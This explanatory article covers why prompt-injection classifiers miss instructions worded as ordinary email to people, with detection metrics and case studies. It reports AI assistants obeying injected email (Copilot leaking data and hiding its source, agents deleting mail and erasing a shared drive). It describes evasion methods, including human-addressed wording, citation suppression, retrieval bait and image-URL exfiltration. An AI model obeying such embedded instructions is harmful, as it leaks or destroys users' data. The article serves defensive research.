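# Why prompt injection classifiers miss instructions addressed to people, and how the gap is measured

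## Prompt injection through email and documents, and the classifiers that screen for it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker gets instructions into the text the model processes, and the model follows them as though they came from the user or the developer. Ordinary offices became exposed when companies connected AI assistants to mailboxes and shared files, since anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in that employee's mailbox. Companies now screen such text with injection classifiers, models that estimate the probability that a text contains an injection. In an AI-addressed injection, the attacker openly addresses an AI system or tells it to ignore its instructions, which gives a classifier wording to detect. Classifiers often miss human-addressed injections, in which the attacker writes what looks like a message to a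 person and never mentions an AI system.

### How an email reaches the model

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. According to Microsoft's architecture documentation, when a user types a request, Copilot searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects an organisation's emails, chats and files. It adds what it finds to the request and sends the combined text to the language model, which writes the answer. Microsoft calls this grounding. It gives the model information that was not in its general training text, such as details of last week's budget meeting.

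According to Microsoft's transparency note for Copilot, the product's search matches words and also uses a semantic index, which represents content as vectors (long lists of numbers) and returns items related in meaning to the request. An email about supplier terms can therefore come up when a user asks about contracts. A sender who wants a message retrieved only has to write about something the recipient is likely to ask about.

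Copilot retrieves only what the signed-in user has permission to open. This restriction stops one employee from reading another's files through the assistant, but it doesn't check who wrote the text, so Copilot can still retrieve a stranger's email from the user's mailbox. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that Microsoft Search indexes text that a sender has hidden in an email's body or attachment, so Copilot may retrieve words the recipient never saw. It also reports that Copilot can read any shared mailbox to which the user has delegate access, so an attacker could send instructions to a general enquiries address.

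### Why a model may obey text that arrived as data

Microsoft's announcement of Prompt Shields, its injection classifier for developers, describes an attack on an email assistant. The assistant's summary command uses a fixed template, which contains an instruction to summarise the following email in no more than fifty words and then the email itself. An attacker sends a long, ordinary-looking email that, near the end, asks the assistant to find a password-reset email elsewhere in the mailbox while summarising and pass its link to an outside address. The model receives the template and the email as one continuous text, and nothing in it marks the final instructions as the sender's rather than the developer's. Developers train these models to follow instructions in plain language, which is also how emails are written.

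*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, formally defines the model's input as a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message and d is the data (retrieved documents, emails, web pages and tool outputs). The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as content. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and writes into u. In an **indirect prompt injection**, a third party places instructions in d for the assistant to read and act on. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same injection may work on one run and fail on the next. The attacker therefore looks for the text most likely to produce the wanted response. Under vendors' published rules, retrieved documents and web pages have no authority to instruct the model, but *SoK* cites controlled measurements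 in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data.

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a *cross-prompt injection attack*, or **XPIA**. *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025) distinguishes it from a user prompt injection attack (UPIA), in which the user types the malicious prompt. The host document is the email, page or file in which the attacker places an XPIA, and the payload is the part that states what the attacker wants done. In its account of its defences, Microsoft divides the possible harms into leaks of the user's data and actions the user never intended. In one of its examples, the assistant emails a phishing link to the victim's colleagues, and the message passes the usual checks for forged senders because it comes from the victim's account.

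Damianakis and Psounis distinguish jailbreaks from injections, though many people call both "jailbreaks" and Microsoft's own pages file jailbreaks under direct injection. A jailbreak attacks a model's safety training to obtain content the model would otherwise refuse to produce. An injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Getting a company's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, even though it breaks only the company's own rules. If a model has no system prompt, coaxing forbidden content out of it is a jailbreak, since there is no instruction to override. The difference matters for email because a payload can be a request that would be proper from the right person, such as a request to forward some messages. A filter that screens for forbidden content has little to detect in such a request.

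### From a score to a decision

Suppose the email with the password-reset request arrives at a company that screens what its assistant reads. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describes the usual arrangement. The application sends the text to a detector, which returns a score *p*, its estimate of the probability that the text contains an attack. If *p* is at least a **threshold** *t*, the application counts the result as a detection and blocks the text. If *p* is lower, the application passes the text to the language model and treats the low score as evidence that the text is safe.

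A detector may read only part of an email. Biswas cut every input to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a few hundred words of English. With that limit, the detector would not read an instruction at the end of a long email unless the operator split the email and scored each piece.

Biswas ran each detector on harmless prompts from a public dataset and set its threshold *t* at the 99th percentile of the scores, so that about one harmless prompt in a hundred would count as an attack. The thresholds for three of the detectors were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, so all three would have flagged a prompt that scored 0.03, even though that score looks safe.

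An invented example gives the measures that evaluators use. A detector scores four attacks at 0.95, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, and five harmless emails at 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. With the threshold at 0.50 it catches two of the four attacks. The **miss rate**, the share of real attacks that score below the threshold, is 50%. Researchers also call it the false-negative rate. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so it is 50% too. One of the five harmless emails scores above the threshold, which makes the **false-positive rate**, the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, 20%. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

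| Threshold | Attacks caught | Miss rate | Recall | Harmless emails flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 3 of 4 | 25% | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 4 of 4 | 0% | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

**AUROC**, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks texts, regardless of the threshold the operator chose. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has twenty possible pairs of one attack and one harmless email. The attacks at 0.95 and 0.80 each outscore all five harmless emails, the one at 0.40 outscores four, and the one at 0.10 outscores two. The attack scores higher in sixteen of the twenty pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. With a threshold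 of 0.96, this detector would still have an AUROC of 0.80 but would miss every attack.

Operators have a strong reason to keep false positives low, because attacks are rare. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, roughly one in 100,000. At that frequency, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about a thousand false alarms for every real attack. The proportion may differ in email, but an office that loses genuine messages to quarantine every day will soon raise the filter's threshold or switch it off.

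### Three kinds of detector

The detectors that researchers test most often are small text classifiers. To make one, a developer takes a compact language model that has already learned general patterns of English and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on texts labeled "attack" or "harmless". ProtectAI v2, from the security company Protect AI, is built this way on a model named DeBERTa-v3 and labels each text SAFE or INJECTION. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models that write an assistant's answers typically have billions, so a classifier this small needs little computing power to run on every incoming document. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) observes that injection detectors mostly appear as released products rather than as academic papers. Outsiders therefore learn much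 of what they know about these detectors by testing them.

A second approach uses a general-purpose language model as a judge. Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, whether an input contained a prompt injection, and calculated the score from the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. A judge needs no special training on attacks, but it costs more to run and, because it follows instructions, an attacker can aim instructions at it. Biswas tested this on roughly 210 malicious inputs by adding a short passage that told the classifier the content was verified safe and that it should answer no. The judge then missed 31 attacks it had caught before and caught 10 it had missed. The same passage backfired on the two small classifiers in the comparison. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 108 attacks it had previously missed and ProtectAI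 v2 caught 104, and neither missed any it had caught before. The passage combined a false assurance, a command and an open address to a machine, so the test doesn't show which of these raised the scores, but it does show that an attack can become much easier to catch when the attacker addresses the software.

A probe is a detector that reads a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer, instead of the words themselves. Microsoft researchers built one called TaskTracker. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) examines detectors that produce a score before the model writes anything, early enough for an application to quarantine the prompt before the model uses a tool. Because a probe might detect either the presence of an injection or the model's compliance with it, the study computes AUROC separately for injections that the model followed and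 those it ignored. Probes need access to the model's internal workings. A company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks this access and must depend on the vendor.

### What Microsoft discloses about its classifiers

Prompt Shields is the classifier that Microsoft offers to developers who build on its cloud. Microsoft says it trained the classifier on known injection techniques in multiple languages and continually updates it for new ones. The company calls the classifier probabilistic, meaning that it makes a successful attack less likely but may not catch every instance, and says that detecting indirect injection with certainty is still an open research problem. Because the classifier is trained on known techniques, an attack that resembles nothing in the training data may get through until someone reports it.

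The current documentation lists Prompt Shields among the guardrails of Microsoft Foundry, a platform for AI applications, and separates attacks in the user's prompt from attacks in documents. The document attacks it lists include commands to falsify information, gather or delete data, defraud the user and spread malware, as well as text openly addressed to the AI, such as instructions to disregard its rules. Developers choose whether a detection blocks the text or only adds a note to the record. Either way, the service returns two true-or-false values, one for whether it detected an attack and one for whether it filtered the text. An outside tester can use these to count misses and false alarms, but cannot calculate a meaningful AUROC or see how close a missed attack came to the threshold. The documentation gives no error rates. A promotional post, Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure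 Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety*, says the product's awareness of context reduces false positives, but gives no figure. The launch announcement warned that indirect attacks are harder to detect because they can look like simple, innocuous instructions and blend into everyday email.

Even less is public about the classifier inside Copilot. Microsoft says that XPIA classifiers detect and block injections "at multiple layers" of the product, alongside other defences that limit what a successful injection can do. The security documentation does not specify the model, training data, threshold or miss rate, or whether Prompt Shields is one of the classifiers, although Microsoft has said that it internally uses the techniques it offers to customers. According to Nakibly, when an injection is detected, Copilot ignores the suspect instructions in the retrieved material, and the customer's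 security staff can find a true-or-false flag in their logs. In October 2025 that flag covered injections in files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and came with a reference to the file. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) documents that the classifier can fail on a real email.

In 2026 Microsoft added a second, earlier checkpoint for email. Its customer notice *MC1422060* (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, the company's mail-security product, would screen incoming messages for injections that try to extract data, discover an assistant's tools or expose its system prompt. The preview began in July, and in September Microsoft postponed the general release by a month, to early October. The feature is on by default for customers with the higher-tier licences. It classifies messages with detected injections as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them, so they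 never reach the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve them. The notice includes instructions for administrators to report false positives, but no false-positive or miss rates.

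## EchoLeak and other reported attacks written as ordinary email

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case of an injection addressed to a person getting past a vendor's own classifier. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security startup Aim Security, built it in 2025 as a demonstration. The attacker emails a Copilot user from outside the organisation. When the user later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email, follows the instructions in it and leaks internal information to the attacker's server. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim never has to open the email or click a link, though the victim does have to use Copilot.

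### From discovery to disclosure

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. In January 2025 they had a working demonstration of the attack and reported it to Microsoft's Security Response Center. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to the same month. Microsoft applied that fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

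Gruss said the fix took five months from the initial report, which he considered very long for a flaw of this kind. He blamed the delay partly on the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams inside Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim held back its research until the fix was complete, and the flaw was publicly disclosed on 11 June 2025.

In the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated it 7.5. Both organizations assumed that the attacker needs no account and the victim doesn't have to do anything. Microsoft's score was higher because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could also tamper with some data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA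 recorded no exploitation in its assessment of 14 June, and Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. The catalogue's one-sentence description calls the flaw "AI command injection" that discloses information, and doesn't mention a classifier. What is publicly known about how the email got past Microsoft's screening comes from Aim.

### How the email got past the classifier

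Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Aim got past Copilot's XPIA classifiers "simply by phrasing the email" as though its instructions were for the recipient. The researchers left out any mention of AI, assistants or Copilot specifically to avoid detection.

Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the model received its text alongside the user's question and followed the instructions in it, even though they were ostensibly addressed to someone else. An attacker can therefore remove every reference to a machine, which is the most obvious sign of an injection, without necessarily making the instructions less effective.

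Aim again worded an instruction as if it were for a human reader, this time to hide the attack. Copilot normally cites the material behind an answer, which would have shown the victim that a stranger's email was involved. The researchers told the "email recipient" never to refer to the message, and gave compliance as the reason. Copilot left the email out of its references.

They also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Its retrieval system is not public, so they assumed that it splits long messages into pieces and matches each piece to the user's question. They wrote one very long email in sections, introduced each as a guide to a different personnel topic, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in every section. In Aim's demonstration, this was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email in response to questions on various topics.

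The instructions made Copilot put sensitive information in the address of an image in its answer. The address was written in a form that Copilot's link filter did not recognise. The victim's browser then tried to load the image through a Microsoft service that the page's security rules allowed, and that request carried the information to the attacker's server.

Microsoft's classifier missed the email, which was addressed to a person but would not have passed as normal correspondence with a careful reader. Aim published only fragments of it. In one, the researchers ask for the most sensitive information in the "context" or in previous messages as the value of a named variable. An employee would find that baffling, and would probably also wonder why a personnel guide repeated the same request under every heading.

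### What one bypass can establish

Ravia offers two explanations for the miss. The first is that good collections of real injections are scarce, while injections can take almost any topic, tone, phrasing or language, so a developer has too few examples to train a classifier properly. The second is that the email's instructions could easily pass for instructions to the recipient, which makes detection "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)". Collecting more examples will help less if a genuine request can contain the same words as an attack. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was not surprised by the result. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary on Ravia's report, he writes that such classifiers "can easily be defeated".

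EchoLeak is one bypass of one classifier whose design Microsoft has not disclosed. Ravia does not say how many emails the team tried, what scores they received or what share got through, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from the case. Ravia also does not report a matched pair. To show that the addressee made the difference, Aim would have had to send the same email with the same payload addressed openly to Copilot, and see the classifier catch it. Reddy and Gujral state that a crude email telling Copilot to ignore its instructions would have been flagged. That is plausible, but they worked entirely from public material and did not reproduce the attack.

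Reddy and Gujral also print a line of sample wording, introduced with "for example", to illustrate the kind of email Aim described. Readers can easily mistake it for the original. Running that line through a classifier tests an academic illustration of EchoLeak rather than the email that got past Microsoft's defenses.

A later Copilot case suggests that whom the instructions address may not fully explain why an attack succeeds. In early 2026 the security company Permiso tested emails that addressed Copilot by name, and *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes the results. Copilot detected the plainest version and refused to summarise it. When the testers surrounded the instruction with more legitimate business text, Copilot in Teams produced a normal summary and added the attacker's content at the end. Outlook's summary button sometimes ignored the instruction. Permiso could not see which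 defence had worked or failed in each product, but its results suggest that the length and realism of the surrounding email can matter even when the attacker addresses Copilot openly. EchoLeak's email was also long and full of office topics.

Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside email, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Changes like these can stop a leak even if the classifier still misses the email, so they don't show whether the classifier has improved. In its statement to Goldman, Microsoft promised additional layers of defence but didn't say whether it had retrained the classifier.

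### LLM scope violation

Ravia concludes that defenders should look at what an outsider's text makes the model do with other people's data. The proposed name for the warning sign is **LLM scope violation**, which occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was an email from outside the company, and the trusted data was everything else in Copilot's context, including the chat history and internal files.

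The idea adapts the principle of least privilege from computer security, which holds that each program should have only the access its job requires. The sender of an outside email has no right to open the company's files, but Copilot can open them on the user's behalf, so a sender who can direct Copilot gains access to them. Ravia wants a specific name for this because such names have helped before. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. Once they had singled out overflows in the stack, one region of memory, they could design a defence for it.

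Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own term. He attributes EchoLeak to an old fault, that a model receives trusted and untrusted text together, and Gruss told Goldman much the same. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, and Willison is right that the fault predates EchoLeak. But the proposal does change what information a detector would need, because an email in isolation does not show whose data a model will use in response.

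The definition is harder to apply than Ravia's example suggests. A customer's email asking for a copy of last month's invoice also comes from outside and refers to information held inside the company, but is legitimate. Whether a violation occurs depends on what the user asked Copilot to do and whether Copilot fetches the invoice unprompted, so a detector would also have to track the source of each text and the user's request. Aim, which has a commercial interest in the idea, says it has built a guardrail on this principle, but Ravia gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for it.

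### A business pretext with an open address to the assistant

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that at first resembles EchoLeak. The sender greets the recipient, follows up on restructuring documents from a recent meeting and lists tasks such as finalising job descriptions. The payload is meant to get an employee's name and address sent to an outside site that poses as a compliance system. OpenAI says that outside researchers reported the attack in 2025 and that it worked 50% of the time in testing.

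Halfway through, however, the sender turns to "your assistant tool", says it is fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles and tells it what to submit. This is an injection addressed to an AI, with a business pretext. The pretext may well make it harder to catch than a bare command to ignore previous instructions, but a classifier that responds to mentions of an AI system would have plenty to detect. The case therefore cannot show how well classifiers handle instructions addressed to people.

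The 50% is also an attack success rate, not a miss rate. It is how often ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which compiles reports from the web and connected accounts, followed the injected instructions. The test used one user request, which asked the agent to research the day's emails and every source that might be relevant to the process for a new employee. That wording helped the attacker because it encouraged the agent to follow up whatever the emails mentioned. OpenAI also says products that screen inputs do not usually catch such well-developed attacks, but it gives no figure.

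The security company Radware prints the same email in full in *ShadowLeak*, its account of how it developed the attack. Radware reports that its final method succeeded every time in repeated tests. Neither company says how many runs it counted, and the two figures may not refer to the same text, because Radware describes the printed email as one of several working variants. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day and found the flaw fixed in early August.

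Radware's failed attempts help explain why its researchers ended up addressing the assistant. The agent refused when they asked for personal data to be sent to an outside address, and again when they presented this as the user's request. They made progress after they named one of the agent's tools in the email, told the agent to keep trying if the connection failed, and had it encode the data first. EchoLeak's payload only required Copilot to write an answer containing an image, whereas Radware needed the agent to open a web address itself. An attacker who wants an assistant to operate a particular tool may have to include directions that make no sense to a human reader, which gives a classifier more evidence of an attack. Radware did not test its final email without the references to the assistant, so how much they contributed is unknown.

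### Requests to delete emails and tidy a shared drive

Two cases from the second half of 2025 are worded more like EchoLeak. In both, the attacker wanted an AI agent operating a web browser to destroy the user's data rather than leak it.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes an attack email written by the company's own red team. The testers posed as the user's employer and asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", adding that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude was processing the inbox and deleted the user's messages without asking. After Anthropic added new defences, Claude identified the email as apparent phishing and did not delete the messages.

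The email is probably a human-addressed injection, since a security team could plausibly send staff such a request and nothing Anthropic quotes from it mentions an AI system. This can't be confirmed because Anthropic published only a description and a few phrases. An employee would take the remark about confirmation as reassurance, but it also discourages an agent from pausing to ask its user. Across 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios, the attack success rate was 23.6% without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic gives no separate rate for messages that imitate an employer, and the figures measure what Claude did, not whether a separate classifier flagged the text.

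The other case concerns Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. In *From Inbox to Wipeout*, Rousseau (2025) describes how a friendly email asking the recipient to organise a shared Google Drive led Comet to erase the drive's contents. The user had connected the browser to Gmail and Google Drive. In The Hacker News's (2025) example, the user asks the agent to check the inbox and complete all recent organisation tasks. The agent searches for relevant messages, finds the attacker's and follows its instructions. Rousseau calls this excessive agency, where the assistant goes far beyond what its user explicitly requested.

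The user's request makes this case especially hard for a classifier. In EchoLeak, the victim only wanted an answer to a question, so any instruction in an email was out of place. Comet's user had asked the agent to act on instructions in email, and a request to tidy a shared drive was the kind of message it was supposed to find. A filter that blocked every such request would also block the genuine ones and leave the user's task undone.

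## Why wording alone cannot separate an attack from a normal request

A request to tidy a shared drive, like the one that led Comet to erase a user's files, is routine when a colleague sends it. If an attacker sends the same words, a classifier that reads only the text must give both messages the same score. Few attacks are exact copies of harmless messages, but the more the two kinds of text overlap, the less accurately any possible text-only detector can separate them.

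### What makes a request an attack

*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers on access to company data, describes an email assistant that drafts replies for a user named Alice. Bob, who has no access to her files, emails to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction for the assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose a date that encodes the figure. The assistant finds revenue of $7 million and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May, which Alice approves and sends. The researchers point out that Alice's manager might also email to ask for the project's revenue. The honest and the malicious request can seek the same information, "but what matters is who is asking".

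The example doesn't support the argument well, because no manager would hide the question or want the answer as a date. A classifier that read Bob's whole email would therefore have something to detect. The argument works better for a plainer attack, in which Bob asks what the project earned and the assistant tells him. Even then, only the text is indistinguishable from a normal request. The assistant can usually see the sender's address too, though an attacker who has taken over the manager's account will have the right one.

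Whether an instruction is an attack depends as much on what the user asked for as on who sent it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells the reader to send a completed report to an address. That sentence is part of the text to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. The researchers therefore classify each injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that receives it.

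*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports a test with 4,200 pairs of business emails. One email in each pair falsely claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to reply, and the other made a neutral request. When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta's open model LLaMA-3.3-70B wrongly replied to 54% of the emails with the false claim and 50% of the neutral ones. When the user had authorised replies, it correctly answered more than 97% of each kind. A reply to the same email could be right or wrong depending on what the user had asked for.

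The assistant's permissions also matter, since an assistant that can open only the email in front of it has no revenue figure to give away. The same text becomes an ordinary phishing attack if the assistant ignores it and Alice answers Bob herself. How a text arrives can also settle whether it counts as an injection. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) labels anything a user types straight into a chatbot as free of injection, because users are unlikely to attack themselves.

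Even blatant attack phrases also appear in harmless text. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, ran the web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite. They searched for nearly 4,000 known attack phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, and only 43% of the 27,860 matches were injections. Tutorials, documentation and news articles can contain the same phrases, so the researchers had to examine the surrounding page to decide whether a phrase worked as an instruction to a machine. Google had the same problem in its own web scan, where many matches came from research papers and security articles.

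Meta has narrowed its classifier's job in response. The first version of Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model card for the smaller second-version classifier, Meta dropped the label because the objective was "too broad to be useful". The classifier now looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. This target is clearer, but it excludes an email that simply asks for a revenue figure. OpenAI compares the remaining problem to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A false statement that a manager has approved a request can have exactly the same wording as a true one.

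### The limit for a detector that reads only text

Let A be the probability distribution of attack texts and B the distribution of harmless ones. For any set of texts S, A(S) is the chance that a random attack belongs to S, and B(S) is the same chance for a random harmless message. The **total variation distance** between A and B is the largest gap between these chances that any set can produce:

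TV(A, B) = max over S of |A(S) − B(S)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no texts in common.

A detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it passes. Call the flagged set F. Recall is then A(F) and the false-positive rate is B(F), so

recall − false-positive rate = A(F) − B(F) ≤ TV(A, B).

The inequality holds for a detector of any size, however good its training data. It also holds for a detector that makes some decisions at random, because such a detector is an average of deterministic ones.

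Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between attacks and harmless messages is 0.3. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate can then catch at most 31% of attacks. To catch 90%, it would have to flag at least 60% of harmless messages.

Researchers have used the same inequality to study software that detects AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a matching limit on AUROC, ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.755 when TV is 0.3. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if a detector can examine several independent samples from the same source, the distance between the combined distributions grows towards 1, so even a small difference becomes detectable. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the number of samples needed as proportional to 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples the number. Combining samples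 could help against an attacker who sends a long series of messages from one account, but it does little against EchoLeak, which needed only one email.

The limit is statistical, so more computing power can't overcome it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a different, computational limit. It shows mathematically how to construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones.

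### How rewording and context change the limit

An attacker who rewrites an AI-addressed injection as a message to a person makes its wording more like that of a normal request. The invented figures below show how much this can hurt a detector's performance. They assume the detector can tell only which of four kinds of message it has received.

| Kind of message | Harmless messages | Attacks before rewording | Attacks after rewording |
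|---|---|---|---|
| Tells an AI to drop its instructions | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Makes an unusual request of the reader | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Makes a routine request of the reader | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Makes no request | 50% | 0% | 0% |

TV is the sum of the gaps in the rows where attacks are more common than harmless messages. The rewording lowers it from 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Detection at a 1% false-positive rate falls much more, from 63% of attacks to 4%. Before the rewording, a detector could catch 63% by flagging every message that addresses an AI, plus a tenth of the unusual requests. Afterwards, its best option at the same false-positive rate is to flag only a tenth of the unusual requests. The inequality would have allowed 51%, so even the best possible detector can fall far below the maximum it gives, particularly when the operator can tolerate few false alarms.

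Context can raise the limit on how well a detector separates attacks from genuine requests. Suppose attackers and people entitled to the answer ask for a project's revenue in exactly the same words. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of texts is 0, so a detector that reads only the text can't catch a larger share of the attacks than it flags of the genuine requests. Now suppose it can also see the sender, and 90% of the attacks but only 5% of the genuine requests come from outside the company. TV rises to 0.85, and flagging every outside request catches 90% of the attacks with a 5% false-positive rate. Extra information can't lower the limit, because a detector can ignore it. Detectors that read context, such as the one in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), try to use this information.

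Some ambiguity may remain even when the assistant considers everything it can see. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If the assistant can't check the approval, a true claim and a false one look the same. Let p be the probability that the assistant acts on such an email. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Here TV is 0 even with the sender, the user's request and the earlier conversation included.

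Their theorem applies only where an honest and a malicious situation look identical to the assistant, and the researchers don't claim that every deployment has such a pair. A trustworthy record of approvals would let the assistant tell the two refund requests apart. But each kind of check covers only some claims, and an attacker can choose a claim that the assistant cannot check.

### Twenty attacks in a million messages

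An operator who is missing attacks can lower the threshold, but because attacks are rare, this can produce many false alarms for each attack caught. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated this effect for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intruders. If 20 of a million emails were attacks, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 20 attacks, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

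The next table combines these proportions with the illustrative TV of 0.3, which caps the number of attacks that any text-only detector could catch.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught, at most | Share of alarms that are real, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 6 of 20 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6 of 20 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 6 of 20 | 0.06% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 8 of 20 | 0.008% |

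If the operator raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 10%, the office gets 90,000 more false alarms, while the maximum number of attacks caught rises by about two. Axelsson concluded that the usefulness of such a system depends more on its false-alarm rate than on its detection rate. He thought the false-alarm rate would have to be around one in 100,000, and he expected staff to learn to ignore the alarms if most were false.

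Evaluators of injection detectors apply the same reasoning, though usually with looser limits. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Jacob and colleagues used 0.1%. At that rate, their own detector caught 65.3% of the attacks in their benchmark, and Meta's original Prompt Guard caught 9.4%. If those rates carried over to the million messages, the better detector would catch 13 of the 20 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

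Nobody knows whether 20 in a million is realistic for email. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million web addresses, but they didn't examine email, and their keyword search couldn't find injections worded as messages to a person, which are the attacks at issue here. A company that attackers target might also receive many more. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Ten thousand quarantined emails would disrupt an office badly, but ten thousand requests to confirm an action might be tolerable if spread across enough employees.

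### Attackers still have to ask for something

An attacker can remove every reference to an AI but must still ask for something valuable, and that request may make the text unusual, as it did in several known attacks. The EchoLeak email contained a request for sensitive information as the value of a named variable, Radware's researchers had to include directions for a particular tool, and Bob wanted revenue expressed as a date. A detector that learned to recognise such oddities could perform well on attacks that never mention an AI.

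Damianakis and Psounis provide broader evidence that much of an attack's construction can be recovered from its text. They instructed a text encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, to represent how each attack was constructed rather than what it asked for, and then grouped the vectors without using labels. The groups' agreement with the researchers' own classification of the attacks was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. But this test compared attacks with one another, whereas a classifier has to tell them from ordinary mail. Attacks that politely ask for a document could be easy to tell from other attacks and still look just like genuine requests.

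The oddities also came partly from the assistants' limits. Aim hid data in an image address to get it out of an answer that Copilot had written for its own user. Bhatt and colleagues describe a "fully agentic" mode in which the assistant sends replies without review. An outsider who wants a figure from such an assistant can ask for it and wait for the reply. As companies let assistants do more on their own, attackers will have less need for strange requests.

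A real trace can also have little practical use. In the invented four-row example, every attack asks for something and half of the harmless messages don't, so TV stays at 0.5 or above however the attacker words the request. To fully use that difference, the detector would have to flag every message that makes a request, including half of the office's legitimate mail.

Detector tests can only partly show how much real attacks and real email overlap. TV is at least as large as any detector's recall minus its false-positive rate, so a good result proves that the texts differ. The result from Jacob and colleagues implies a TV of at least 0.65 on their benchmark, but many of the attacks in it openly told the model to ignore its instructions. A bad result proves much less, because a better-trained detector might do well on the same texts. This limit applies to Biswas, who recorded scores near zero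 for harmless-sounding instructions placed in documents, and to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who found that two Meta classifiers could barely separate their paired emails, all of which mentioned an assistant.

Nobody has measured how much the wording of attacks and normal requests overlaps in real email. A good estimate would need a large collection of real human-addressed injections, which are scarce, and attackers could change their wording as soon as the estimate was finished. The overlap would also vary between mailboxes. A finance department receives genuine questions about revenue every day, so an attacker's question about revenue is harder to pick out there than in a warehouse that almost never receives such questions.

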